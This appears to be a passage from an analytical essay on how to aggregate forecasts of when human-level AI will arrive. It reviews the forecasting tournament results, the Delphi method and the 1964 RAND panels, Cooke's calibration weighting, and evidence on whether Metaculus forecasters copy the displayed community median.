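People in the tournament may also have had less private information to lose than Estimize users, some of whom may have known the companies firsthand. Satopää and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that when the Syrian civil war began, few volunteers could have had inside information about how it would end. They suspect that forecasters' information differed more as a question's closing date approached and news came out. If so, showing forecasters the crowd's distribution would suppress private information mostly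 near the closing date, when forecasting is also easiest.

The comparison groups also had different information. Blind users on Estimize still saw the Wall Street consensus, so the site's own consensus added only a second professional-quality number. Independent forecasters in the tournament often had no such benchmark for questions about events such as border clashes, so the crowd's distribution was much more informative for them and could improve their individual forecasts more.

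Updating matters because tournament questions stayed open for about 100 days on average and most people forecast each one only once. Scores averaged accuracy over all the days a question was open, so a poor first forecast could hurt someone's score for months. A person who joined late could learn from the distribution that something had happened, even without reading the news. On Estimize, Da and Huang compared forecasts made within 24 hours of each other, which left little room for this benefit.

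Finally, the tournament asked mostly yes-or-no questions, and on these, seeing the distribution can help a group in a way that doesn't apply to earnings forecasts. In the earlier example, half the group says 90% and half says 50% out of ignorance. If the uninformed half see the distribution and move to its mean of 70%, the group's mean rises from 70% to 80%, closer to what the informed members believe. An uninformed earnings forecaster would probably start from Wall Street's number instead of a neutral midpoint. Extremizing corrects the same underconfidence without showing forecasters the distribution, so a group whose forecasts are already extremized would gain less from seeing it.

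### What carries over to AI dates

The tournament's results are evidence for showing people the distribution if the aim is to improve individual forecasts. The same may be true of forecasts of AI dates, since few people have private information about the distant future. In the 2022 paper, Satopää and colleagues recommend that organisers of long-range forecasts give people relevant base rates and then average their answers.

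But their analysis used "long-range" to mean up to 60 days before a question was settled, and it excluded questions open for more than 180 days. Like Estimize users, tournament forecasters also got regular feedback, which people forecasting human-level AI don't get.

A method that does better on average can do worse on a single question. One first-year question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, so the answer was yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Such surprises partly average out over 85 questions, but the arrival of human-level AI is a single event.

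Extremizing does not transfer well to AI timeline surveys. With a = 2, it turns 25% into 10% and 75% into 90%. On Metaculus's question about the first general AI system, the quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036 would become the ends of an 80% range instead of a 50% range, while the median stayed in November 2030. That extra confidence would be justified only if forecasters had relied on largely different evidence. If they had read the same benchmark charts or seen the same median, the range would be too narrow. If they also shared a bias towards late dates, extremizing would lower the probability of an early arrival when it should rise.

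The tournament's best results came from teams, which had no systematic display of members' forecasts. Team members who commented more tended to be more accurate (r = −0.19 between the number of comments and the Brier score in the first year), although this may be because keener forecasters commented more. Team members could share the reasons for their forecasts, which a distribution of numbers doesn't show. An AI survey could therefore let respondents exchange reasons while hiding their predicted dates.

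## The Delphi method: private answers first, then feedback and revision

An organiser who wants both independent answers and an exchange of views can collect the answers before the exchange starts. The oldest formal way to do this is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panel members don't meet. They answer a questionnaire privately, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually two or three times.

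Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical average at the end. In the classical version, a panel on AI dates would work like this:

1. Members list the milestones they think matter, and the organisers merge the lists into one questionnaire.
2. Each member privately gives the year by which each milestone has an even chance of happening. The organisers work out the median and the quartiles.
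3. Members see these figures and answer again. Anyone whose date lies outside the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, either revises it or gives a reason for keeping it.
4. Members see the new figures together with the anonymous reasons, and answer a last time. The median of these answers is the panel's forecast.

In Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, made the interquartile range central to the procedure because it determines who has to defend an answer. He and his colleagues wanted to weaken three habits of committee members, who give way to glib arguments, hold on to opinions they have stated in public, and follow the majority. Anonymity deals well with the first two habits but less well with the third, since the summary of answers shows every member where the majority stands.

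The first published use of the Delphi method was a study for the US Air Force. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) recounts that the experts estimated how many bombs it would take to cause a specified amount of damage. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave the aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group, but a panel can reach consensus without being reliable. Nobody could check the bomb estimates against an outcome, so the researchers could observe only whether the experts agreed, as is the case with most AI timelines today.

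Answers in Delphi exercises nearly always converge. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most RAND exercises a wide first-round spread of answers narrowed with each further round.

### What the 1964 panels expected of thinking machines

Some of the earliest systematic forecasts of AI came from a Delphi study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). It had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14 or 15 replies per round.

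The table follows three items through the rounds in which the panels gave dates. The first questionnaire had only asked for ideas.

| Item | Second questionnaire: median (quartiles) | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
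| A machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | Different question | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

For questions that a panel answered more than once, the final interquartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. The range narrowed least for the automation panel, to 0.73 of its original width, and most for the science panel, to 0.60.

By the diversity prediction theorem, narrowing of this size makes members more accurate on average even if the consensus stays exactly where it was.

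The study covered a good deal of what people now call AI. Gordon and Helmer print exact medians for only some items. They list the items from earliest median to latest, so for the others the table gives the limits implied by their place in that order.

| Item | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | 1971–1975 (science panel), 1974–1979 with correct grammar (automation panel) | Free online tools in the late 1990s, fluent ones from the mid-2010s |
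| Office automation that displaces 25% of the work force | 1974–1979 | No displacement on that scale |
| Widespread automatic decisions in management | 1979 | Software now makes many routine decisions, but the item is too vague to date |
| Widespread robot services, including household work | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners are common, general household robots are not |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2020s |
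| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Partial autopilots in the 2010s, driverless taxis in some cities in the 2020s |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | Experimental implants for patients |

Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reviewed the study for RAND and found that many of its predictions had come true, including translators. But the panels did badly at predicting when AI advances would happen, and nearly all their errors were dates set decades too early. Recent AI forecasters have mostly predicted dates that were too late, so neither bias is a permanent feature of expert opinion.

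The IQ machine is the item closest to a modern AI timeline, and feedback made the panel's forecast for it worse. In the third round, the middle half of the panel's dates ran from 1985 to 2025, which includes the years when language models learned to read and answer IQ tests. In the next round it ran from 1984 to 2000, ending two decades too early, and the median moved five years earlier, further from the right answer. Gordon and Helmer found that the final interquartile range was on average about as long as the distance to the median date, with a third of it before the median. For a date 26 years ahead, that would be roughly 1981 to 2007, so the panel agreed more closely than usual about the IQ machine, even though its forecast was less accurate than usual.

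One item proves little, however, and the wording of this one changed during the study. The original question was when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The science panel also considered that question and put the date decades away, "if ever". The automation panel then got the IQ test instead, and in the last round a note explaining that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions. Each change made the feat easier or clearer, and either could have brought the dates forward and closer together without any influence from other members' answers.

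Panel membership also changed between rounds, and time passed. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the war panel estimated the probability of another major war. None of the members who answered both times raised their ten-year figure, and Gordon and Helmer attributed the fall to the events of those seven months. If an AI panel took half a year over its rounds, it would be similarly hard to tell whether feedback or news had changed its forecasts.

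Members of the population panel shared an error from the start. They expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were just over 6 billion. Gordon and Helmer report that the panel's first and last curves did not differ significantly. The summary could not correct a belief that almost everyone on the panel already held.

Some critics of the Delphi method objected that medians and quartiles count against a forecaster with an extreme view who may turn out to be right, and Gordon and Helmer partly agreed. They wrote that they should have pressed dissenters harder for reasons and given others a chance to criticise those reasons, even if that required another round. They also acknowledged that the summary exerts "anonymous social pressure", which they considered milder than the pressure in a meeting.

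### The record on accuracy

Researchers have since tested Delphi on questions with known answers, usually in laboratories and with students. Rowe and Wright reviewed these tests in 1999 in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. The comparison with the plain average of people who never exchanged answers matters more for surveys. Delphi was more accurate than that average in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.

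Rowe and Wright's later chapter breaks down the twelve-to-two count, and the support is weaker than it appears from the total.

| Accuracy of Delphi against the plain average of separate answers | Studies |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 5 |
| Better on most questions, or by a margin that was not significant | 5 |
| Better only under certain conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Worse | 2 |

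Two of the five clear successes come from the same team and may be separate analyses of the same data. If so, four data sets showed a clear gain and two showed a loss. In both experiments that showed a loss, panels became less accurate than in their first round on most questions (seven of eight in one, three of four in the other). Counting studies doesn't show how large the gains were, and an organiser has to weigh them against months of work and the members who drop out after each round.

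Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi panels became more accurate over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would, which favours using Delphi for AI timelines. Jolson and Rossow tested computing staff and naval personnel, whose estimates improved on questions from their own field and got worse on other questions. People who know little about a subject have no good reason to hold on to their first answer, so they drift towards an average of guesses. It is unclear how far anyone is an expert on when human-level AI will arrive. If nobody has much expertise, Jolson and Rossow's result suggests that Delphi could make the forecasts worse.

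Accuracy also depends on the number of rounds. In one of the experiments it rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it rose until the fourth and then leveled off. Rowe and Wright recommend three rounds of structured questions, and advise against adding more just to force agreement when members have settled on different answers for good reason.

Improvement between the first round and the last does not show that feedback helped, because people may do better just by thinking about a question twice. In two of the studies, groups that answered repeatedly without feedback did as well as the panels that received it, or better. Gürçay and colleagues' students, by contrast, gained nothing from answering twice, so whether answering again helps probably depends on the question and on how hard people thought the first time.

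RAND itself published the harshest verdict on Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called the conventional method an "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". His *Delphi Critique* argues that the procedure produces manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus, and that experts' and laymen's answers are mostly indistinguishable. Fred Woudenberg's 1991 literature review similarly concluded that panels converge mainly because the summary pressures members to conform, not because information spreads among them.

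The accuracy tests cannot settle this because most of the published ones gave participants only the summary as feedback. If Sackman and Woudenberg are right, people who see only the median should change their answers often, without reliably becoming more or less accurate, while people who see arguments should change their answers less often but become more accurate when they do. Rowe and Wright tested almost exactly these predictions.

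### Medians or reasons

In their 1996 experiment, people made forecasts and then revised them under one of three conditions. One group just answered again, another saw the mean and median of other people's forecasts, and the third saw other people's reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth, unlike the larger changes in the other two groups. An earlier study by Best found that showing people reasons along with averages worked better than showing averages alone.

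So the objection to Delphi holds against the simplified version that most laboratories have used, but is much weaker against the classical version, which includes written arguments. Rowe and Wright suggest going further than the classical version by having every member give a reason, not only those outside the quartiles, because two people may choose the same date for different reasons.

A hypothetical panel shows how the type of feedback could matter for AI forecasts. Five experts forecast 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033 and 2040 for an event that happens in 2036. The fifth expert chose 2040 because of a shortage of power equipment that the others had not considered. Before any feedback, the mean forecast is 2032.6, which is 3.4 years too early. If all five see the median of 2031 and move halfway towards it, the mean falls to 2031.8, which is 4.2 years too early, because the fifth expert moves furthest.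 If the other four instead read the fifth expert's reason and move their dates two or three years later, the mean rises to 2034.2 or later.

Arguments can mislead too, and a fluent one may persuade more people than it should. Some methods let panel members talk between private estimates. Two studies favoured this over Delphi's written feedback, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. Rowe and Wright suspect that conversation gives the most eloquent members back some of the influence that anonymity had taken from them.

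Bolger and Wright (2011) argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists can have the opposite problem of giving too little weight to others' views, and that involving and motivating them more can reduce it. They too recommend detailed reasons as the best guide to the truth. The goal is for people to change their minds in ways that bring them closer to the truth, which Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call virtuous in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*. Reading everyone's reasons takes time, but Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no sign that panels of up to 19 members became overloaded or lost interest.

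### Three other methods with a private round

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is in effect a two-round Delphi with a discussion between the rounds. A group at the University of Melbourne developed it while competing in the same IARPA tournament as the Good Judgment Project. Each expert looks into the question, privately gives a lowest and a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then see one another's anonymised answers and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clarify the question and bring out evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average these.

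SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements, usually a median and quartiles. A facilitator reveals them, and the experts discuss the differences. The group then agrees on one probability distribution, meant to represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This gives a decision-maker a single distribution and a record of the reasoning for it. But the final step includes no independent answers, so the initial private judgements are the only evidence of how far the experts disagreed.

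Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, needs no exchange at all. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity, and they do the same for a set of test questions whose true answers the organisers know. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth falls below the lowest figure 5% of the time, between the lowest and the middle 45% of the time, and likewise on the upper side. Let p be these four expected shares, s the shares that actually occurred and N the number of test questions. The mismatch is

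2N · Σ s ln(s/p)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives this probability.

On 20 test questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 18 times, with one miss on each side and the rest evenly split, gets a calibration score of 1. The score falls to 0.62 with four misses and 0.006 with eight, again evenly split. The organisers multiply this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and use the product as the expert's weight in the combined forecast. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. An expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges, because the calibration score varies far more than the reward for narrowness.

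Weighting by test results has some support from the Delphi literature. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment in which averaging only the best experts' estimates improved accuracy when those experts were identified by an outside measure, but not when they were identified by their own confidence. For AI timelines, suitable test questions are hard to find. Organisers could ask about past benchmark scores or the length of tasks AI completes, but Sarma and colleagues warn that experts who are well calibrated on those questions may not be well calibrated on the date of human-level AI. Weighting also doesn't correct a bias that all the experts share.

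In 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI built models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that required estimates of quantities such as an attack's chance of success. It got these estimates from a Delphi study with human experts and from language models simulating experts. Both groups started from AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks. A private first round is less useful for the simulated panel because the errors of Spiro's three language models correlated at 0.77 without any exchange between them, and several experts simulated by one model are unlikely to be more independent. The largest staged exchange on AI questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, used human forecasters and lasted months.

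### Showing agreement and hiding disagreement

Delphi singles out people who disagree with the group. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025; revised November 2026), a theoretical paper, asks whether a platform should instead tell people only when a colleague agrees with them. In the paper, the danger is that confirmation makes forecasters unresponsive to new evidence, not that they copy each other.

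The model has two experts, A and B, and a question with two equally likely answers. Each expert knows whether their ability is high or low. Each receives a private signal, reports an answer they can't alter, receives another signal and reports again. Between the two reports, the platform may show A's first answer to B. A decision-maker sees all four reports and acts on them. The correct answer is then revealed, and the market pays each expert according to how able the record makes them look. An able expert has more reason to trust new evidence than a less able one, so the less able are tempted to stand by their first answer.

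Suppose first reports are right 70% of the time, and B's second signal contradicts the first and cancels it out. With no feedback, B's first answer now has a 50% chance of being right. If B learns that A gave the same answer, the chance rises to 70%, and B may well repeat the first answer, in which case the decision-maker never learns of the second signal.

If the platform reveals half of the agreements and none of the disagreements, and B knows this, silence is weak evidence against B's first answer, because it is more likely if A disagreed. The probability of silence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 if B's first answer is right and 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 if it is wrong. After silence, the chance that B was right drops to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.85), or 43%. If the platform reveals 90% of agreements, silence lowers it to 34%. Once the platform reveals a large enough share of agreements, even a less able B prefers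 to report the new evidence.

Under Lukyanov's conditions, the best rule is to reveal just enough agreement to reach that point and never to reveal disagreement. Revealing more would only move people out of the silent group, where they revise, into the confirmed group, where they may not. If the platform revealed disagreements as often as agreements, people would learn nothing from silence. With two colleagues, the platform can use a simpler rule, confirming B's answer when both agree with it and otherwise saying nothing. This beats both complete secrecy and full disclosure.

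In Lukyanov's illustration, the best rule produces only about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure. That could be worthwhile on a platform with thousands of similar questions, but it would be undetectable on a single question about AI. The result also assumes that experts care about their reputation, know the platform's rule, and give informative first reports. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores their signals and no disclosure rule makes any difference.

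The best policy also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Lukyanov shows that in a case where selective disclosure is best if both errors are equally bad, complete secrecy is better if missing one of the two outcomes is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Many people who plan for AI would say that being unprepared for an early arrival is far worse than preparing for one that doesn't come. For them, the model supports blind revision more than selective feedback. But the experts in the model share only their answers, so it has no bearing on the main finding about Delphi, that reasons are the feedback most likely to help.

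### The first round as a control group

A Delphi organiser who keeps the first-round answers can compare the same people's answers to the same questions before and after feedback. Rowe and Wright prefer this to comparing separate groups, because differences between people don't affect the result. They note that panellists who expect others to read their answers may think harder than ordinary survey respondents, so a first round can be better than a normal blind survey and make the feedback look less useful than it is.

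The saved answers show the total change between rounds, but to isolate the effect of feedback, the organiser also needs some members to revise without seeing any. Suppose both halves of a panel start with a median that misses by 5 months on short-term AI questions. After revision, the median misses by 4.5 months in the half that saw the consensus and by 4.2 months in the half that saw nothing. Feedback therefore left the first half's median 0.3 months less accurate than revision alone would have. Someone who compared only that half's first and last rounds could attribute its whole 0.5-month improvement to the feedback.

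On long-range questions, the organiser has to wait to learn which round was closer, so the earlier answers are worth keeping. Because Gordon and Helmer printed the quartiles from successive rounds, readers can now see that the third-round range for the IQ machine was better than the fourth. If a survey shows its median before people first answer, it has no record of what they would have said without it, and later analysis can't reliably reconstruct those answers.

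## Metaculus: when the community prediction is visible and whether people copy it

A Delphi panel collects a private answer from every member before anyone sees a summary. Metaculus, which hosts the best-known public forecasts of when general AI will arrive, does this only for the first people to forecast on a question. Later forecasters can see the community prediction, the site's displayed consensus, before they answer.

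### What forecasters see, and when

Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens. It says this avoids giving "inordinate weight to the very first predictions", which might bias later ones. This protects against the failure in Simoiu and colleagues' experiment, where a running consensus based on three poor answers never recovered. But later forecasters can still see the consensus before giving their first answer, which Estimize prevented from November 2015.

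Any Metaculus user can hide the community prediction with an account setting. The site includes these users' forecasts in the same median as everyone else's, so readers can't tell how many of the forecasts in it were made blind.

Metaculus also wants its users to influence one another. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* presents the comments under each question as a feedback loop in which forecasters learn from each other and refine their estimates. The Delphi experiments support this, since seeing other people's reasons helped more than seeing their average. But the question on general AI had about 670 comments by mid-2026, and the median appears beside the entry form, so a visitor in a hurry will see it and few of the reasons.

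Two other rules affect which forecasts count toward the community prediction. It leaves out bots by default. Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it or has changed the percentage in their settings. The site's main AI timeline, the question on general AI, is scheduled to stay open for 179 years. If that counts as its lifetime, a forecast lapses after almost 18 years, so the rule has had no effect on that question.

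### How the site weights forecasts

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest. The weight of forecast n is proportional to

e^√n

The site then takes a weighted median. According to Metaculus, this means that when a question has N forecasters, about √N of them must forecast or update before the median changes much. The table shows how the formula divides the weight.

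| Forecasters on the question | Newest forecasters who together hold half the weight | Share of the weight held by the oldest half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 4% |
| 400 | 26 | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 54 | less than 0.001% |

On a question with 1,600 forecasters, the 54 people who forecast most recently have as much weight in the community prediction as the other 1,546 combined, and the most recent 200 have 93% of the weight. People who forecast while the median was hidden soon lose almost all their influence unless they update. On a popular question that has been open for years, almost all the weight goes to people who could see the median when they last forecast.

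Giving recent forecasts more weight can help the median recover from early errors. Suppose the first displayed median is eight years too late, later forecasters' own estimates are right on average, and everyone moves halfway from their own estimate to the displayed median. Once a new wave of forecasters holds nearly all the weight, the median is four years too late. It is two years too late after a second wave and one year too late after a third. With a plain running mean, the early forecasters would keep more of their influence.

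Outright copying is more damaging because it can freeze the median, which moves only when more than half the weight lies on one side of it. If forecasters who entered the displayed number hold 30% of the weight, the median changes only when more than 71% of the remaining weight lies on the same side of that number. If they hold half the weight, the other forecasters can't move the median at all.

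Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a second consensus, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and stayed hidden until a question closed. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction, which is a recency-weighted median. Giving more weight to skilled forecasters therefore barely improved accuracy that year.

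### What copying earns

Metaculus ranks forecasters by two main scores. The baseline score compares a forecast with an impartial starting point, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. If p is the probability that someone gave to the outcome that happened, the general formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* reduces to

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Metaculus's baseline score gives 100 to a forecaster who was certain and right, and 0 to one who said 50%. The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question. It is 100 times the average of ln(p/q) over the other forecasters, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome and q is the probability each of the others gave. Metaculus averages both scores over the time the question was open.

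Suppose five people forecast an event at 80%, 85%, 90%, 93% and 96%. A newcomer has good evidence that the true probability is 96%. The table shows the newcomer's expected scores.

| What the newcomer enters | Expected baseline score | Expected peer score |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed median, 90% | 72 | 1.6 |
| Their own estimate, 96% | 76 | 4.2 |

Copying the median loses only 5% of the baseline score but more than 60% of the peer score. The baseline leaderboard, described in *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, adds up scores over many questions, so someone who copied the median on a hundred questions like this one could expect about 7,200 baseline points but only 160 peer points.

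When Metaculus announced the scores in 2023, a user asked whether someone could collect endless baseline points by entering the site's average everywhere. Staff agreed that constant copying would earn a high baseline score, since the community prediction is usually a good forecast. They said that hidden periods reduce the problem somewhat and that they would act if monitoring showed it was serious. One idea was a leaderboard based on each person's last forecast before the hidden period ends. Another was an accuracy measure that ignores forecasts on or very near the community prediction. An older proposal would subtract the community prediction's score from each forecaster's, so that copying would earn zero.

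Forecasters still have a reason to take the median into account. On a given question, the peer score is a rescaled baseline score minus an amount that depends only on the other forecasts. The forecast that best combines the forecaster's own evidence with the displayed median therefore maximises both scores. Peer scores remove most of the reward for copying without thinking, but as on Estimize, a careful forecaster still does best by moving part of the way towards the median.

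Some forecasters defend copying by comparing it to buying an index fund. They argue that people defer to the median only while they expect it to beat their own judgement, and would defer less if copying made it worse. But people need feedback to notice that the median has got worse, and they get little on long-range AI questions. The case for deferring is also weaker on AI in general. On resolved yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.127 across all topics but 0.210 on AI, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

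### Looking for copying in resolved questions

If people copy the displayed median, forecasts should bunch around it as more arrive, and the interquartile range should shrink. Partial copying would also make the median approach its final level more slowly, in several steps in the same direction. Both signs can be looked for in 626 resolved yes-or-no questions, all with horizons of less than a year, over the first quarter of each question's life.

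| Forecasters so far | Average interquartile range | Average move of the median since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 percentage points | |
| 4 | 22 | 11.6 points |
| 8 | 21 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 21 | 7.2 |
| 32 | 21 | 7.4 |

The range stayed at about 21 points from the fourth forecaster to the thirty-second, and the direction of one move did not predict the direction of the next. Copying evidently did not increase as more people forecast on a question.

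The later moves are also larger than they would be if forecasters copied heavily. If the forecasters had been independent, drawn from an unchanging pool and weighted equally, the moves would have shrunk by a factor of about 2.8 between the first doubling in the table and the last. They shrank by a factor of only 1.6, probably because of news and the extra weight the site gives to recent forecasts.

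But these tests miss copying that is equally common at every stage. Suppose 30% of forecasters always enter the median and the rest have views that follow a bell curve. The copiers would pull the quartiles inwards, so an observed range of 21 points would correspond to a range of about 38 among the rest. The observed range would stay flat as forecasters joined, as it did. The test could detect copying that began only when the median appeared, if that happened between the fourth forecaster and the thirty-second.

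The distribution of individual forecasts gives more direct evidence of copying. Metaculus users strongly favour multiples of five, but they also favour the exact current median, even when it is not a multiple of five. Independent forecasts also cluster near a median, but few people would choose a number like 37% on their own, so some copying takes place. It is unclear how much, because that depends on how many more forecasts fall exactly on the median than one point to either side.

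Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a fall of 0.012 in the median's Brier score (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.026 to a rise of 0.002). Most of the improvement came with the first ten or so forecasters. Copying could produce this pattern, but correlated errors are enough to explain it, since Diebold and colleagues found a similar pattern among economists who could not see one another's forecasts.

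For AI timelines, the sample's main weakness is that it leaves out questions with horizons longer than a year, because Metaculus had been poorly calibrated on those, and questions that ask for a date. Forecasts of general AI fall into both groups.

### Agreement that doesn't come from the display

People can also converge because they consult the same outside source. Many forecasters now use language models, whose errors are highly correlated with one another. Spiro tested whether these errors had affected the community prediction on 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He compared the last community prediction before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether it had moved towards the forecasts that three later language models gave for the same questions.

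The community prediction had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both had also moved towards what eventually happened. Once Spiro controlled for this, the models' separate effect was small and not statistically significant. The estimate implies that the community prediction rose by about half a point when the models were 20 percentage points above it.

Spiro calculates that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions. But the top of his 95% confidence interval implies a move of only 1.5 points for a 20-point gap, so a large early effect is unlikely. The timing limits the result more than the sample size does, because the second reading came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have relied on it for forecasting and the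 models he used for comparison did not yet exist.

Language models have since become much better forecasters. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the site's Summer Metaculus Cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised ones. Human forecasters therefore have better reasons to copy a model than they did in early 2023. Excluding bots from the community prediction doesn't prevent this, because a person can enter a model's answer as their own.

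Similar errors wouldn't prove that people had copied, however. Spiro found that people's and models' biases across five topics were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. On the 16 technology questions from that period, both the community prediction and the models overstated the chance of "yes" by an average of 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models learned biases people already had. The resemblance disappeared on questions that resolved later, but only eight of those were about technology, so this could be chance.

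The way Metaculus awards points may cause another shared bias. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that when an event can happen at any time, a forecaster who gave it a high probability may collect the reward soon, while one who doubted it must wait for the deadline. If people prefer earlier rewards, they gain by overstating the chance that the event comes early.

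Hoga and Lehmann tested this with individual forecasts provided by Metaculus. They classified its yes-or-no questions by hand and compared 775 about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When people gave a probability of 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. The gap remained after they balanced the two sets by topic and compared forecasts by the same 202 people. Impatience may not be the only cause. The chance that an event will happen before its deadline usually falls as the deadline approaches, so forecasts that people neglect to lower will also end up too high.

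The arrival of general AI is an event of this kind. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, so their median is ten years. If they value rewards 5% less for each year of delay, Hoga and Lehmann's formula gives 7.6 years as the best median to report. Hiding the consensus wouldn't remove this incentive to report early dates. The incentive would make forecasts too early, whereas the AI forecasts that Todd reviewed were mostly too late. The spread of the forecasts wouldn't reveal either bias.

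### The questions on general AI

Metaculus asks about two levels of general AI. The full version requires a single unified software system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation with text, images and audio in which judges ask hard questions to expose it as a machine. According to *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, the system must also have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions, show expertise in many fields, pass difficult intelligence tests and be able to explain its actions. The "weakly general" version sets lower standards but also requires one system that can explain itself.

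*Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the full definition as both too strict and too lax. The definition requires robotics, where progress has lagged, so a system that could do most remote office work might not qualify. But it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system that met it might be unable to do most remote work. The article adds that the forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. That could push their errors in the same direction whether or not they see the median.

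In 2020, the median for the full version was about 50 years away. The table shows later readings.

| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Forecasters | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | | | The Decoder |
| 2023 | October 2031 | | | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 – April 2043 | 1,437 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
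| August 2025 | August 2033 | | About 1,800 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | 2033 | From 2029 | | 80,000 Hours |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 | About 1,900 | Metaculus |

These forecasters are not stuck in an information cascade. Their median date moved earlier by about 25 years between 2022 and 2023, although everyone who changed it could see the old one. During 2025 it moved later by about three years, and by mid-2026 it had moved earlier again by nearly three.

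The reversals may be due more to who had forecast recently than to forecasters changing their minds. Between February and August 2025, the number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to about 1,800. Under the site's weighting, forecasters who had not updated since February together held at most about 4% of the weight in August. Newcomers predicting later dates could have produced the whole shift even if no earlier forecaster changed their view. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the site's forecasts have been less accurate on questions where they moved more.

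The middle half of the distribution narrowed from nearly 16 years in December 2024 to about eight and a half years in mid-2026. Most of this narrowing, which could look like herding, happened because the median date was closer, as one would expect from people who are less sure about more distant events. The range was 2.2 times as wide as the time remaining until the median date in both December 2024 and February 2025, and about 1.9 times as wide in mid-2026.

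The range is also a poor measure of disagreement. On a date question, each forecaster enters a probability distribution, and the site combines these into one. Like the single curve from the survey of AI researchers, the combined distribution doesn't show how much individual forecasters differ, and copying would reduce those differences.

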